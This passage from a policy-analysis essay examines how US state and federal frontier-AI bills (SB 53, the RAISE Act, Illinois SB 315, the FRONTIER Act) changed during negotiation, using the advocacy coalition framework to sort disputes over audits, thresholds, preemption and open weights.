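The order of events does not fit the framework's prediction well. The main instruments, including the ban on dangerous releases, were already gone when Wiener started again in 2025, and legislators were still negotiating fines and revenue thresholds that September. If types of instrument belong to the policy core, as Sabatier thought, supporters gave up part of their core before the details, the reverse of what the framework predicts. If instruments are secondary aspects, as Ingold and colleagues classify them, the prediction holds, but almost trivially, because little in a bill except its purpose would count as core.

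A simpler explanation is that the sponsors gave up clauses without changing their beliefs. They accepted a weaker bill in 2025, when the alternative was probably another veto. A year later, Encode and the Secure AI Project were asking Congress for mandatory audits.

### New York's version of the same trade

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in less time. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and by the time the final text was agreed, it had lost its ban on releasing dangerous models and its rule for distilled ones. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, the same cut as in California. According to CSIS, the final version also lacks the initial version's mandatory audits and whistleblower protections. CSIS describes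 a "lock-in effect", in which the milder SB 53 became the benchmark and other states' bills moved towards it.

Copying California also made New York's law stricter in places. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and the final law added loss of control to the risks it covers. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

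Illinois then made audits compulsory in SB 315, in 2026, within about a year of industry defeating the provision in two other large states. Opponents of audits had won a delay, but as of December 2025 supporters had not conceded the point for good.

### What twenty organisations agreed on

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Their letter is the best available record of what a broad group of supporters regarded as a minimum. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted evaluation and auditing to be mandatory and independent, and federal law to be a floor that states could add to.

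SB 53 does not meet the first two demands, because each developer writes its own framework and nobody has to audit it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes much closer on standards and audits, but it does not meet the demand about states because it would stop them from adding rules on three subjects. The floor that Representative Trahan proposed in November would remove that obstacle. Anthropic's October draft, which let evaluators certify themselves and gave officials no power to write standards, met none of the demands.

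The signatories also wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Future of Life Institute. The word "plausibly" no doubt made signing easier, since a sceptic can accept that extinction is possible without thinking it likely. The signatories justified their request by citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, so some of them may have changed their minds because of new evidence. The letter does not show how many of the consumer groups already held this view but had no earlier occasion to say so.

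All three demands concern who writes the standards, who checks compliance, and which governments may add rules. The signatories left out most of what the standards would contain. They did not mention licensing, compute thresholds or open weights, or ask for the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants. They wanted more examination of models before deployment, but did not explicitly ask for a power to block a release. These omissions let groups sign together even though they would probably have disagreed over a detailed bill. Their disagreements would return as soon as an agency began to draft its standards.

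No union, large civil-rights organisation, AI company or open-source group signed, and neither did the research institutes DAIR and AI Now. A missing signature is weak evidence by itself, since a group may never have received the draft, but the text gave some of them little reason to sign. The signatories mentioned whistleblowers and children's chatbots as further subjects for Congress, but not discrimination or jobs. A company would have had to endorse the statement that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own rules.

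Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, had warned safety advocates against such broad alliances. Writing after governments had turned away from safety as a theme, he asked which of their 2023 recommendations the advocates would give up, and argued that they would have to make real changes to their agenda to win support from both parties. He expected alliances with opponents of automation or data centres to bring quick wins but lasting political damage. Unions supported SB 53 without adding unrelated demands on employers, which is evidence against part of his warning. But his question about concessions was a good one, and it is not answered in the September letter.

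### The six disputes, sorted

The table applies the four tests to each dispute. The placements reflect how the groups behaved up to early December 2026, and another incident or election could change them.

| Dispute | Room to bargain | Evidence of movement | What has not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Large | California's revenue line rose fivefold in weeks; the EU and FRONTIER use tiers | Thresholds still miss dangerous small models |
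| Regulating models, uses or companies | Large | The EU and California do more than one; civil-society groups of both kinds wanted model rules in Europe | Some businesses and open-source developers still reject model rules |
| Federal preemption | Large for most groups, small for a few | Federal proposals went from a ten-year moratorium to a narrow ceiling and then a floor | Some groups want states to lead whatever Congress offers |
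| Power over a model's release | Moderate | California and New York dropped release bans; Anthropic went from asking for penalties after the fact to accepting a power to block | Campaigners for a prohibition do not accept testing as a substitute |
| Which harms come first | Small within one bill, large across several | Child-safety groups accepted frontier standards as the first demand; California passes separate laws | No frontier law lists discrimination or psychological harm as a catastrophe |
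| Open weights | Small | Opponents of a ban accept some regulation; Anthropic asks for equal testing and no ban | Publication is irreversible, and equal tests would still block some open releases |

The framework suggests why compute thresholds come first. Researchers can count operations, estimate costs and list the models above a threshold, so both sides argue from much the same data, which is one of the conditions for learning. No comparable data could settle whether a wrongly rejected job applicant deserves attention before a possible victim of a pandemic. Legislators have avoided that dispute by passing separate bills.

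The classification of the open-weights dispute is the least certain, because supporters have hardly tried to bargain over it. The third test gives the clearest reason to doubt that they could settle it that way. A government can suspend a closed model for 45 days and then restore it, but nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Staged access for verified users would be a compromise, but not for people who defend open weights because they distrust gatekeepers.

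The dispute over power over a release has more intermediate positions than any other, from publication to emergency orders, and Anthropic has held several of them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which reversed its position on licensing, both fit the prediction that groups with a material interest change their positions more freely. These changes don't always lead towards agreement. Anthropic changed its position within a month, promising to revise its October draft after critics attacked it, and it could change back.

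### Why preemption became the main bargaining chip

Although Sabatier placed the level of government in the policy core, negotiators have traded over it more than over anything else. Many of the people involved prefer state or federal rules depending on which government will pass the rule they want. At the September 2025 hearing, Wiener said that one federal regulation would be ideal, but that Congress had never passed even a basic privacy law and he did not expect it to act soon. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for supporting him, and in his veto message Newsom linked the case for California acting alone to the lack of federal action.

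SB 53 itself contains a preemption clause, which overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The law also lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, provided that the federal rule is at least as strict. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Common Sense Media supported SB 53 and later signed the letter that asked Congress to preserve state powers. These positions are consistent if the groups object to losing strong rules rather than to a higher government overriding a lower one. Preempting local rules was a small concession, though, since cities were unlikely to regulate frontier models.

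Preemption is also easy to divide, because negotiators can change which subjects it covers, how long it lasts, when it starts, and whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling for state laws. Companies want preemption more than anything else from Congress, so supporters of regulation can ask for large concessions in return. They have this leverage only because California, New York and Illinois passed laws. A fourth strict state law would increase it further, so even groups that would be content with a federal rule have a reason to keep campaigning in the states.

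However, the policy-core label is accurate for some supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI objected to the June draft on the principle that states should lead, and unions have practical reasons to prefer the states. Offers that satisfy Encode may therefore not satisfy the Alliance or the unions.

The label "secondary" can also mislead. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a detail that would be easy to compromise on, yet the same figure appears in President Biden's executive order, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Sponsors can keep it without believing it is the right number, because a sponsor who chose another would have to defend it, and developers would have to check their models against two thresholds. Audits look like a matter of procedure but were much harder to agree on, and industry fought them in both California and New York.

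The main issue in a trade over preemption is who gains and who loses. Under the June draft, catastrophic-risk groups stood to gain while child-safety and civil-rights groups stood to lose. The July bill came much closer to placing the losses on the groups that stood to gain. It still posed a risk to other groups because it was loosely drafted, but its sponsors could fix that without anyone having to change their mind about states' rights.
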